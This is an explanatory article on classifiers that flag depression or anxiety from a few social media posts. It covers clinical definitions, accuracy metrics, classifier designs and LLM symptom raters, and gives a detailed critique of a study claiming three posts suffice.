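# Detecting Depression or Anxiety from a User's First Social Media Posts: Accuracy, Privacy and Consent

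## What does it mean to detect depression or anxiety from a few posts?

Research on detecting depression and anxiety from social media uses computer programs to assess, from what people write online, whether they may have a depressive or anxiety disorder. The program is usually a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories. It scores a user's posting history (the account's posts and comments in chronological order) and, if the score is high enough, flags the user as possibly depressed or anxious. The earliest systems used months of writing. Later ones use a short history, from a few hundred posts down to a handful, and some researchers claim that three are enough.

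A program can be good at using a few posts to identify people who write like members of a depression forum without being good at identifying people whom a psychiatrist would diagnose. The two groups overlap, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same.

### The conditions

Clinicians reserve the term depressive disorder for something longer and more pervasive than the low days everyone has. *Depression*, a World Health Organization fact sheet, requires low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest in activities, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Poor sleep, changes in appetite, tiredness, low self-worth and thoughts of dying often accompany it. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine listed symptoms in the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause real distress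 or impairment. The clinician also has to rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or the depressive phase of bipolar disorder.

WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025) describes these disorders as intense and excessive fear or worry that is hard to control, typically lasts at least several months, and interferes with daily life. They differ in what the person fears. People with generalised anxiety disorder worry about many everyday matters, those with panic disorder worry about the next panic attack, and those with social anxiety disorder fear humiliation or rejection. The American Psychiatric Association's *What are Anxiety Disorders* sets a minimum duration of six months for social anxiety disorder. Many people have depression and an anxiety disorder at the same time.

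Both definitions rely on duration and impairment, and posts are poor evidence of either. A post may contain the word "hopeless", but it seldom shows how long the feeling has lasted or whether the writer still gets to work.

### Screening and diagnosis

Clinics often start with a questionnaire when checking for depression or anxiety. The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) asks how often someone has been bothered over the last two weeks by nine problems: little interest or pleasure in things, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire for generalised anxiety disorder, is scored the same way, with a maximum of 21, and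 covers nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 10 or more on either questionnaire as reason for a full assessment.

Screening means testing people who have not sought help, to find those a clinician should assess. Diagnosis happens during that assessment. A questionnaire can screen people by itself, but it cannot establish why someone scores high.

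A symptom score and a diagnosis can differ substantially, even when an interviewer asks all the questions. *Common mental health conditions*, by Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues, reports the 2023/4 results of England's national survey of mental health. Interviewers asked about the frequency, duration and severity of 14 kinds of symptom over the past week, and the answers were combined into a total score. A total of 12 or more suggests that a GP should pay attention. An algorithm then checked the same answers against the criteria for particular disorders. In total, 18.3% of adults scored 12 or more, but nearly half of them (8.6% of all adults) did not meet the criteria for any specific disorder. Others, mostly people with generalised anxiety disorder, met the criteria but scored below 12.

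The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) concluded that an inaccurate diagnosis can send a person towards the wrong treatment and obscure the social causes of their difficulties. It therefore matters that a classifier's flag is at best a screening result, and an unusual one, since nobody has asked the person anything.

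### Why look at posts at all?

The argument for detection starts from the number of people whom health services do not reach. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) estimates that 332 million people had a depressive disorder in 2021 and 359 million had an anxiety disorder, a category in which WHO includes post-traumatic stress disorder. Each group made up about 4% of the population. Only about 9% of people with depression received what the researchers called minimally adequate treatment, defined as a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight sessions of psychotherapy. Among 15- to 19-year-olds with depression, an age group that is among the heaviest users of social media, fewer than 5% did.

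Rich countries do better, but many people there still go untreated. *Mental health treatment and service use* (Clery, Morris and colleagues), which reports on the English survey, found that 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms were in treatment, up from 24.4% in 2007. Clery, Morris and colleagues point out that some of the rest have mild conditions that will pass without treatment, so not all of the gap is due to neglect. The US agency for mental health and substance use, SAMHSA (2026), found that 57.7% of adolescents with a major depressive episode and 50.9% of adults with any mental illness received treatment in 2025.

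Many cases have no diagnosis either. Liubertiene and colleagues report that two thirds of the people the English interview identified as having a common mental health condition said a professional had diagnosed one. Only 3.3% of people with phobias had a phobia diagnosis, though they often had a diagnosis of depression. Care is also slow. In the Centre for Mental Health's *Big Mental Health Report 2026*, which covers England and Wales, a third of respondents said they got worse while waiting for help from a GP or a charity. In India, over half of more than 13,000 patients surveyed had waited more than a year to reach professional support, according to The New Indian Express in *A crisis within* (2026).

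Many people write about their distress in public. Safa, Edalatpanah and Sorourkhah (2023), in *Predicting mental health using social media*, list motives such as finding or offering encouragement, pushing back against stigma and explaining one's own behaviour. Researchers can study these posts without recruiting the writers or paying them to fill in forms. They hope that some people describe their distress online well before they tell a doctor, and that a program could detect it.

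The hope that detection would help is reasonable, but the same surveys give reason to doubt how much it would achieve. Of the people the English interview identified, 84% already believed they had had such a condition at some point, so a flag would tell most of them little new. When SAMHSA asked Americans who felt they needed mental health treatment why they had not received it, 72.9% thought they should have coped on their own, 61.4% thought it would cost too much, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. A well-worded message might help with the last of these reasons and perhaps, for some people, the first, but it would not reduce the cost of treatment or add clinicians. WHO counts only 13.5 mental health workers of every kind per 100,000 people in the median country, and where treatment is scarce, finding more patients makes the wait for it longer.

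### Where the research began

Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues helped found the field with *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013). They recruited Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site, asked them to complete a depression questionnaire and say when their depression had begun, and trained a classifier on their tweets from the year before that date. The classifier was about 70% accurate. The method is careful but hard to scale, because every user has to agree to take part and answer questions.

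Glen Coppersmith, Mark Dredze and Craig Harman did not have clinical diagnoses for the people they studied in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (2014). Instead, they searched for tweets in which people said they had a diagnosis, and took them at their word. Such a statement is a proxy label, a stand-in for a clinical diagnosis. Membership of a forum about an illness is another proxy label, easier to collect but less exact. A classifier also needs examples of people who are not ill, so researchers use control users, accounts that they treat as healthy, often because they picked them at random. Whether either kind of label matches illness is disputed.

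The first benchmark for early detection, a shared data set on which different teams could compare their systems, followed in 2016. In *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, Losada and Crestani applied the stated-diagnosis method to Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums on particular topics. They searched for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and read the matches by hand, excluding statements such as "I am depressed". They found 137 depressed users and compiled a control group of 755, some of whom they chose because they were active in the depression forum without having depression (many had a depressed relative). They then deleted the post that contained each diagnosis, since a classifier would otherwise just learn the search phrase. They acknowledged that some control users might be depressed and some stated diagnoses false, but expected the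 effect to be negligible. That may be optimistic, since at WHO's global rate of 4%, about 30 of 755 randomly chosen people would be depressed at any given moment.

A system in this benchmark processes each user's writings from oldest to newest and can flag the user at any point. Earlier correct flags score higher.

### Two meanings of "early"

"Sooner" there means after fewer posts. It is easy to hear it as "sooner in the illness", and the two have no necessary connection.

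Someone who has been depressed on and off since the age of 17 might open a Reddit account at 30. A classifier that flags this person after three posts needs little text, but the flag comes 13 years after the depression began. Someone else might join at 15 and have a first depressive episode at 52. A flag on that person's first three posts would be a mistake, or at most a forecast, because the episode is 37 years away. Both cases are plausible. WHO estimates that about a third of the mental disorders present in adulthood had developed by the age of 14 and half by 18. Those figures include conditions such as ADHD that start in childhood, but anxiety disorders also tend to begin young. Among 10- to 14-year-olds, 4.1% have an anxiety disorder and 1.3% have a depressive disorder. Depressive disorders are most common between the ages of 50 and 69.

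The 2016 collection mixes these situations. Some users mentioned a diagnosis they had received within the past week, so nearly all their writing predates it, while others mentioned one from several years earlier and wrote nearly everything after it. Even in the recent group, the illness may have started long before the diagnosis. Depression also comes and goes. Liubertiene and colleagues cite research in which about half of the people treated for depression relapsed within a year of first improving, which implies that many people with a true past diagnosis are well when they post and may fall ill again later.

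Losada and Crestani's collection may not include the first posts from the busiest accounts, because Reddit let them retrieve at most 1,000 posts and 1,000 comments per user. They also excluded anyone with fewer than ten items, so the collection contains no real newcomers.

The depressed users in the collection averaged about 27 words per post or comment and wrote one about every 1.6 days. Three average items therefore total about 80 words, written over less than a week. Clinicians diagnose depression only when symptoms have lasted at least two weeks.

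### How to read the accuracy figures

Researchers test a classifier on users whose labels were not used to train it, then compare its flags with those labels. The table below does this for 100 invented users, 20 with the positive label (a stated diagnosis of depression, say) and 80 controls. The classifier gives each user a score between 0 and 1 and flags those who score above the decision threshold. The two columns show the same classifier at two different thresholds.

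| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the positive label: flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Users with the positive label: not flagged | 4 | 10 |
| Control users: flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Control users: not flagged | 72 | 78 |
| Precision | 16 of 24 = 67% | 10 of 12 = 83% |
| Recall | 16 of 20 = 80% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 2 of 80 = 2.5% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

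Precision is the share of flagged users who carry the positive label. Recall is the share of users with the positive label whom the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of control users whom it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a user generally raises precision but lowers recall. The best threshold depends on what happens to users after they are flagged, which these metrics don't measure.

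Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is 88% in both columns, so it does not show the difference. A program that never flagged anybody would be 80% accurate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low. If the classifier flagged all 100 users, its recall would be perfect but its precision would be 20%. Its F1 would be 0.33, while the ordinary average of the two would be a misleadingly high 0.6.

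AUC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen user with the positive label a higher score than a randomly chosen control user. The invented group contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the classifier ranks 1,440 of them correctly. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier with a high AUC can still flag many users wrongly, because precision also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. One user in five has the label in this group, roughly as in the 2016 collection (15%), but WHO estimates that only about one person in 25 in the general population has depression at any one time.

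## How does a classifier turn a few posts into a judgement about a person?

Software collects a user's posts, sorts them by time, turns each post into numbers, and combines those numbers into one representation of the user. It then computes a score from that representation and compares the score with the decision threshold to determine whether to flag the user. Researchers disagree mostly about how to turn a post into numbers and how to combine the posts, and these two choices largely determine what a classifier can detect.

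In the simplest full version, described in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a classifier on 286,994 Reddit posts. Half came from anxiety forums such as r/Anxiety and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit, so the proxy label is the forum in which a post appeared. Utsa removed web addresses and dropped posts of fewer than ten words. Text-processing software often discards little words such as "I" and "my" as uninformative, but Utsa kept them, and they mattered more than anything else in this study.

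### Counting words

The most basic way to turn text into numbers is to count how often each word occurs. Researchers usually adjust the counts with TF-IDF, a weighting that gives more weight to words that one user writes often and few other users write. Word counts reflect what people talk about at least as much as how they feel. *Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression* (Owen, Antypas and colleagues, 2023) lists the words that most distinguished depressed Reddit users from control users. The depressed users' list included "feel", "life", "people", "woman" and "relationship". The control users' list was mostly gaming words, such as "game", "team" and "player", and included "shiny" and "hatch", which Pokémon traders use. A classifier trained on these counts would treat Pokémon vocabulary as evidence that a user is not depressed.

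Psycholinguistic features are meant to get round this by counting words in different categories. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used program, has dictionaries for categories such as first-person pronouns, negative emotions and health, and calculates the share of a text's words in each. *From linguistic analyses to large language models* (2026), a review of 180 studies, dates the adoption of such dictionaries in depression research to between 2004 and 2015. Utsa's 13 features belong to this tradition. Six measure how positive, negative, neutral or subjective the wording is, two measure first-person singular pronouns, and five describe the post's form, namely its length in words, length in characters, average word length, punctuation and emojis.

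Some classifiers also use the time of day at which someone posts, since poor sleep is a symptom of depression and repeated posts at four in the morning may reflect it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, cite a 2017 finding by Shen and colleagues that depressed users posted at different times from other users. Posting time is weak evidence in a short history, because three posts supply only three timestamps, and a timestamp alone does not show the writer's time zone or whether the writer works nights.

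Utsa put the features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average across the training posts and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standardised value of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average post. Utsa then used logistic regression, which multiplies each standardised feature by a weight fitted to the training data, adds the results and a constant (the intercept), and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s).

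The rate of first-person pronouns received the largest weight, 4.11, compared with 1.62 for the share of negative wording. Since e^4.11 is about 61, increasing the rate of "I", "me" and "my" by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that a post comes from an anxiety forum by 61, if its other features stay the same. This would raise a 50% chance to 98%.

### What the word "I" reveals

Psychologists had reason to look at pronouns because they have long linked low mood and anxiety to self-focused attention, the habit of turning one's thoughts towards oneself. Mor and Winquist (2002), in *Self-focused attention and negative affect*, pooled 226 effect sizes and found that self-focus was associated with depression, anxiety and negative mood, most strongly when it took the form of rumination, or going over the same troubles repeatedly. Attention to one's own thoughts and feelings was more strongly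 associated with depression and generalised anxiety, while attention to how one appears to others was more strongly associated with social anxiety.

People who are more depressed tend to use first-person singular pronouns such as "I" slightly more often. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories and found a correlation of 0.10. The correlation disappeared when people wrote or spoke about impersonal subjects. It also shrank substantially once the researchers adjusted for negative emotionality, a general tendency towards distress, whereas the correlation between negative emotionality and pronoun use remained after they adjusted for depression. *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, 2024) also found a correlation of 0.10 for depression, and slightly higher ones for neuroticism (0.15) and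 rumination (0.14). Frequent use of "I" is therefore weak evidence that someone is prone to distress, and that person may or may not be depressed.

The topic a person is talking about also affects the result. In *Me, myself, and I*, pronoun use tracked symptoms of depression and anxiety when participants recalled a bad memory but not when they recalled a good one. Among participants with major depression, it did not track symptom severity in either case. On Twitter the pattern can even reverse, since people also worry about others. *When are We Worried?* (2026) found more anxiety-related words in tweets with "he" and "they" than in tweets with "I".

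Given these findings, Utsa's result looks odd. A correlation of 0.10 implies that, in a group where half the people are depressed, a random depressed person uses "I" more than a random other person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Direct comparisons of depressed and healthy people tend to find a larger gap, but even that would raise the figure to only about 62%. Yet Utsa obtained an F1 of 0.87 with the two pronoun features alone, when flagging every post would have given 0.67. The likelier explanation is that the forums attract different kinds of post. People go to r/Anxiety to describe their own troubles and to r/AskReddit to ask strangers questions, and a question such as "What is the best film of the 1990s?" contains no "I", whoever writes it. Utsa hid words such as "anxiety" and "panic" from the classifier, and F1 fell by less than one point. That rules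 out a dependence on keywords, but the classifier could still be separating personal accounts from questions.

### From three posts to one score

Utsa combined a user's posts in the plainest possible way, by averaging each feature over the first few. An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that a classifier has two standardised features, pronoun rate and negative wording, with weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. A user writes three posts with the values (1.2, 0.5), (−0.4, 0.1) and (2.0, 1.5). After the first post, *s* is 1.5 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.85. Each further post changes the averages:

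| Posts so far | Average pronoun rate | Average negative wording | Total *s* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1.46 | 0.81 |

The user's score is above the decision threshold of 0.8 after one post, below it after two and above it again after three. This can happen without any change in the person, for example if the second post is about a bus timetable. The rule for when to stop reading therefore matters a lot in systems that can raise a flag at any point.

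The classifier's "probability" is the estimated chance that the user has the positive label, in a population with the same mix of users as the training data. If half of the training examples had that label, as in Utsa's data, this estimate will be far too high for a population in which one person in 25 is depressed.

The classifier could instead score each post separately (0.85, 0.27 and 0.98) and then take the mean (0.70) or the highest score (0.98). Taking the highest keeps low-scoring posts from offsetting one alarming post. But the user's score can then never fall as they post more, so people who post a lot will eventually cross almost any threshold.

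### Why more posts help, and why the gain levels off

A single post is a noisy sample of how someone writes. Averaging cancels some of the noise, but only the part that differs from one post to the next. Let each post's score have variance σ² among users with the same label, and let any two posts by the same person correlate at *r*. The sum of *k* posts then has variance kσ² from the posts themselves and k(k − 1)rσ² from the pairs, and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

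σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Only the second term depends on *k*, and it shrinks as posts accumulate. At *r* = 0.3, an average of three posts has 53% of the variance of a single post and an average of ten has 37%, but no number of posts will bring it below 30%. The remaining variance comes from stable differences between people. Some healthy people write about themselves all the time, and their later posts will look much like their early ones.

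To see what this does to detection, suppose that the average depressed user scores half a standard deviation (of single posts) higher than the average control user, and that the scores follow a bell curve in both groups. The AUC then depends on the size of that gap relative to the remaining spread:

| Posts averaged | Variance relative to one post | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
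| 10 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Here, two extra posts help as much as the next 97. A feature that better separates the groups would help more than either addition.

The formula overstates how informative very short histories are, because it treats all pairs of posts as equally correlated. Three comments from one evening in one thread share a topic and a mood. If they correlate at 0.8, their average still has 87% of the variance of a single post. Measured accuracy may also depart from the curve, because users who have written ten posts are a different group from those who stopped at three.

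### Neural text encoders

A classifier that only counts words can't distinguish "I'm glad I'm not sad any more" from "I'm sad I'm not glad any more". To use word order and context, researchers turned to neural text encoders. These networks learn from large amounts of ordinary text to convert a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. BERT, an encoder that many of these studies use, represents each word using the words on both sides of it. MentalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on text from mental health forums. Researchers then adjust the encoder using posts from labelled users, so that its embeddings separate the groups as well as possible.

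The change to embeddings seems to have improved accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, reviewed models trained on clinical diagnoses or PHQ-9 scores. The average correlation between prediction and label was 0.74 for models that used embeddings and 0.51 for those that used traditional features. The comparison covers only 15 models from 11 studies, on interview transcripts and other texts as well as social media, so some of the difference may come from the data.

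An encoder of this type can process only a limited amount of text at once, 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the case of BERT. Three average Reddit posts, about 80 words, fit easily. But the depressed users whom Owen and colleagues studied had written about 25,000 words each, so the researchers slid a window along the text and had the encoder process it in stretches. Other researchers gave the encoder less text.

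### Choosing which posts to read

Length is one reason to select posts, and relevance is another. Someone with depression may write 500 posts of which 480 concern football, and an average over all of them describes a football fan. The obvious economy, taking the most recent posts, works badly. On the collection that Losada and Crestani had assembled, Zhang and colleagues gave the same network either each user's latest posts or posts that they had selected with a depression questionnaire. F1 was 0.43 with the latest posts and 0.70 with the selected ones. A simpler classifier that used word counts, LIWC categories and topics from the whole history reached 0.63. (These are the best of three runs for each method, which makes all the figures a little generous.)

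Their selection works as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 24 template sentences. Three mention depression outright, such as "I am diagnosed with depression". The other 21 each cover one item of the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a questionnaire on which people rate 21 symptoms from 0 to 3. Examples are "I always cry" and "I am too tired to do things".
2. An encoder converts every template and every post into an embedding.
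3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of each post to each template. This number is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. A post's highest similarity to any template is its risk score.
4. The program keeps the 16 posts with the highest risk scores and drops the rest.
5. BERT encodes those 16 posts. A second network compares them with each other, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted embeddings to form one representation of the user.
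6. A final layer converts this representation into a probability, and the program flags the user if it exceeds the threshold.

The fifth step also takes an average, but with learned weights. In one depressed user's history, a post about taking antidepressants for the first time received a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.06 if all posts had been weighted equally. A post about crying at the end of *Breakfast at Tiffany's* received 0.02. It had reached the last 16 because it resembled the templates for sadness and crying. The weak point of the method is that a post can resemble a symptom template even if the writer doesn't have the symptom.

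Most recent systems share this design and its weakness, which Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *PAT* with the post "Cry. A movie so beautiful!" They replace the similarity score with a network trained on 6,115 Chinese posts labelled for severity. Its F1 on Losada and Crestani's collection was 0.64, with the users divided differently from Zhang's. That was seven points better than an older network of the same general design and about the same as the language model GPT-5.4 (0.63). *WPG-MoE* (2026) changes the final step. It selects posts with templates from the PHQ-9, then weights its sub-models differently for different users, on the grounds that a single classifier has to compromise between people who state their depression openly and people who never mention it.

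Selecting posts by risk score makes little difference for a new user. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built for early detection, every post is included, whatever its score, until there are 16, so a user's first three posts are not filtered at all. An account with 5,000 posts, however, will almost certainly contain 16 that sound gloomy, because the top scores tend to rise with the number of posts. The network that weighs the selected posts has to correct for this.

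### Language models as symptom raters

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge a post without any labelled examples. The researcher gives it the post and an instruction in plain English, and it returns a rating. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, found that LLMs used this way were good at deciding whether a text was depressive but struggled to grade its severity. Conventional classifiers trained on embeddings of LLM-written summaries often graded severity better.

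Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, examined errors in severity ratings using three models and two sets of Reddit posts that already had severity labels. When Chen asked for a label directly, the models rated 47% to 77% of posts as more severe than the existing label. Asking them to reason about the symptoms first reduced this to 18% to 24% for the two larger models on one set, but they still overrated 54% of posts on the other set, which came from mental health forums.

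Chen's third method gives the LLM the narrower task of marking which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms a post shows and quoting the words that support each one. A fixed rule then counts the marks and assigns the label. A clinician can check every mark, and at least 97.7% of the larger models' quotations appeared word for word in the post. The problem was the counting rule, which followed DSM-5 in requiring five symptoms for the label "severe". With that rule, the smallest model missed 47 of the 50 severe posts in the forum set. A clinician asks about all nine symptoms, but someone writing a post mentions only the two or three on their mind. When the models did not mark a symptom as present, they nearly always marked it as unclear. They marked symptoms as definitely absent in under 1% of all judgements.

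### Estimating severity from selected evidence

Later methods combine the two ideas by selecting posts for each questionnaire item and then asking an LLM to fill in the questionnaire. Researchers test them on data from eRisk, a series of competitions that first used Losada and Crestani's collection and later added Reddit users who had completed the BDI-II themselves. The method in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) focuses on whose symptom a post describes.

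The LLM goes through each post and extracts the shortest first-person passage that expresses a BDI-II symptom. Software discards any passage that does not appear word for word in the post, which guards against invented quotations. For each symptom, an algorithm then picks a small set of passages that covers the different things the user wrote, so that repeated complaints of tiredness do not get extra weight. Next, the LLM checks whether any of these passages is about the user. This catches errors such as "they get really violent", which the first step had labelled as agitation although the writer was describing children at a clinic. If at least one passage is about the user, the LLM scores the symptom from 0 to 3. Symptoms with no passages get no score.

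In a comparison with hand-labelled evidence, 17% of the posts that this method kept contained a labelled symptom, against 10% for earlier methods. It kept 86 posts per user, while an earlier method kept 143. On three eRisk collections, it also matched users' own answers more often than competing methods did, counting only the symptoms for which it had found evidence. Leaving the other symptoms blank is sensible, but Manduru and Domeniconi do not do so consistently. If the LLM classifies a passage as being about somebody else, the symptom scores 0, as if the user had denied it. A remark about "our sins" in a theological discussion can therefore change the answer on feelings of punishment from blank to "no".

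Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*. Their LLM first writes a profile of the user from the whole history, covering habits, mood and style of expression. For each BDI-II item, it then uses up to 25 posts, counting indirect evidence (life events, changes in behaviour) as well as stated symptoms. It answers all 21 items, and the sum, from 0 to 63, places the user in one of four severity bands. With GPT-5.2 as the LLM, the method reproduced 42% of users' individual answers in the 2020 data and put 40% of users in the right band, compared with 29% without the profile.

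That dependence on the profile is a drawback when a user's history is short, and Xu and colleagues consider a long record essential. They also warn that their method may underestimate severe cases when strong evidence is scarce. With only three posts, their method would have to guess most of the 21 answers, and Manduru and Domeniconi's would leave most of them blank.

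## How accurate are classifiers that see only a user's first posts?

Utsa claims that three posts are enough to detect anxiety, citing a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.884 on users' first three posts. For each value of *k*, Utsa took every user with at least *k* posts, averaged the 13 features over their first *k* posts, and trained a new logistic regression.

| Posts averaged | Test cases | Precision | F1 | AUC |
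|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 6,088 users | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.941 |
| First 5 | 2,256 users | 0.925 | 0.881 | 0.939 |
| First 10 | 567 users | 0.917 | 0.878 | 0.929 |
| "Full" | 42,645 posts | 0.930 | 0.893 | 0.950 |

The last row gives the score for 42,645 single posts judged one at a time, which Utsa had already reported as the study's main result. Utsa treats it as the score for full histories and, comparing it with the first row, concludes that three posts do almost as well. Nothing in the study shows how well the classifier does with everything a user has written, so there is no way to tell how much worse it does with only three posts. Utsa reports that the "full" model judged only 24 more of the 6,088 users correctly than the three-post model did, but does not explain how a model that judges single posts reached one verdict per user.

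### Control users who did not exist

The control group is a bigger problem. Utsa's posts from general forums came without consistent user names, so Utsa sorted them by time, split them into groups of three, five or ten consecutive posts, and treated each group as one user. One of these "users" might combine unrelated posts by several strangers.

This matters because an average over posts by different people varies less than an average over posts by one person. By the variance formula given earlier, if two posts by the same person correlate at 0.3, the average of three posts has 53% of the variance of a single post when one person wrote them all, but 33% when three strangers did. The averages for Utsa's control users therefore vary less than those of real people would, and fewer of them exceed the decision threshold. With the half-standard-deviation gap from the earlier example, this would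 raise the AUC from 0.69 to 0.70 at three posts and from 0.72 to 0.77 at ten.

By that calculation the advantage at three posts is slight, but the formula leaves out part of the effect. Suppose one healthy person in ten habitually writes about themselves. In a sample of real people, a tenth of the control users would then look anxious in post after post. If each control is instead assembled from three strangers' posts, only about one in a thousand will consist entirely of posts by such writers. Mixing strangers' posts thus removes the healthy people whom a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

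With this advantage, and on the same bell-curve assumption, averaging three posts should have raised the AUC from 0.95 to about 0.98 or higher, however similar each anxious person's posts were to one another. Instead, Utsa's AUC fell to 0.94 with three posts and 0.93 with ten. The second drop could be chance, since only 567 users were left, but the first is less likely to be. Utsa does not test why, but perhaps people who post repeatedly in anxiety forums are harder to recognise than people who post there once, because newcomers tell their story while regulars ask short follow-up questions.

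Utsa reports that no author appears in both the training and the test posts, and counts 183,058 authors in total. Since 86,880 of them wrote the anxiety posts, about 96,000 must be control authors, which is puzzling because the study could not identify control authors.

### What the anxious users had already done

The anxious users were real people who had all posted in r/Anxiety, r/socialanxiety or r/HealthAnxiety, and the test uses the posts they wrote there. A platform could therefore find these users by forum name alone. About 72% of their test posts contain a term such as "anxiety" or "panic", compared with 0.7% of the control posts.

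A user's first post in a dataset may also not be the first they ever wrote. Utsa cites *From Posts to Knowledge* (2024) for the data, in which Rani, Ahmed and Subramani collected posts from five mental health forums between January 2019 and August 2022. A user's first post in such a collection is at best their first in one of those forums since 2019, and the account may be ten years older. Only one of Utsa's six forums, r/Anxiety, is among those five, so the posts from Utsa's other forums, 73% of the total, must have come from another source.

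The masking test described earlier lowered F1 by only 0.6 points, which is evidence against the idea that the classifier just spots keywords. Its mistakes fit the earlier suspicion that it instead separates personal accounts from questions. It missed 2,928 anxiety posts, of which 892 were questions or requests for advice. One missed post asked for strategies for dealing with difficult co-workers. It also wrongly flagged 1,344 control posts, of which 534 were self-critical. One wrongly flagged post came from somebody cross with themselves for procrastinating.

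Utsa also compared the Reddit posts with transcripts of interviews with 35 people, 17 of whom had high scores on a depression questionnaire. Nine of 12 features differed between the groups in the same direction as on Reddit. This support is modest because coin tosses would give at least nine matches about 7% of the time, the questionnaire did not measure anxiety, and the pronoun features, which dominate the Reddit classifier, did not differ significantly between the interview groups.

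Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Anxiety posts contain 6.8 first-person pronouns per 100 words and control posts 3.2, a difference of about one standard deviation. If pronoun rates in both groups followed bell curves, a classifier could sort about 70% of posts correctly, or about 74% if the raw pronoun count were an independent second feature. Utsa reports an F1 of 0.87 from these two features. Either the distributions are far from bell-shaped or there is an error somewhere. An error is plausible because the study gives the F1 for sentiment features alone as 0.79 in one table and 0.69 in another.

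Utsa calls its artificial control users its "most significant methodological limitation" and says the test must be repeated with real, tracked users before anyone draws conclusions about deployment.

### Real users, with the telling posts removed

Researchers had already been working with tracked users for years. Utsa cites one such study, crediting it with an F1 of 0.91 and criticising it for including the same users in its training and test data. But *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017), the study it cites, reports an F1 of 0.65 for detecting depression and divided its data by user.

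Yates and colleagues searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016 for statements such as "I was just diagnosed with depression". Three lay readers checked every match for hypotheticals, negations and quotations, and a user counted as diagnosed only if at least two readers agreed. Users also needed at least 100 posts from before the statement, which left 9,210 people. They matched each diagnosed user with control users who frequented similar forums and posted about as often, for a total of 107,274 controls.

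This collection is unusual in how it treats posts about mental health. The control users had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health. To stop a classifier from using such posts to identify diagnosed users, Yates and colleagues deleted every post by a diagnosed user that appeared in such a forum or contained a depression term. A classifier therefore has to recognise people with a depression diagnosis from their posts on other subjects, such as cooking, football or work.

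The test is harder than real use in one respect, because a platform could see the posts deleted from the collection. Someone who mentions antidepressants in their second post would be much easier to find than results on the collection suggest. In another respect it is easier, because the control group leaves out the people a classifier is most likely to confuse with patients, who talk about mental health but have no diagnosis. Losada and Crestani included such people in their control group, for example worried relatives.

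Kulkarni, MacAvaney and colleagues (2022), in *TBD3*, cut each user's history in this collection to the first 100, 200, 300 or 400 posts and ran four classifiers on what remained. The table gives the F1 of the two neural ones, BERT and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans text for informative short phrases. For the "tuned" columns, the researchers replaced the usual threshold of 0.5 with one they chose on separate users for each length of history.

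| First posts | CNN, threshold 0.5 | CNN, tuned | BERT, threshold 0.5 | BERT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

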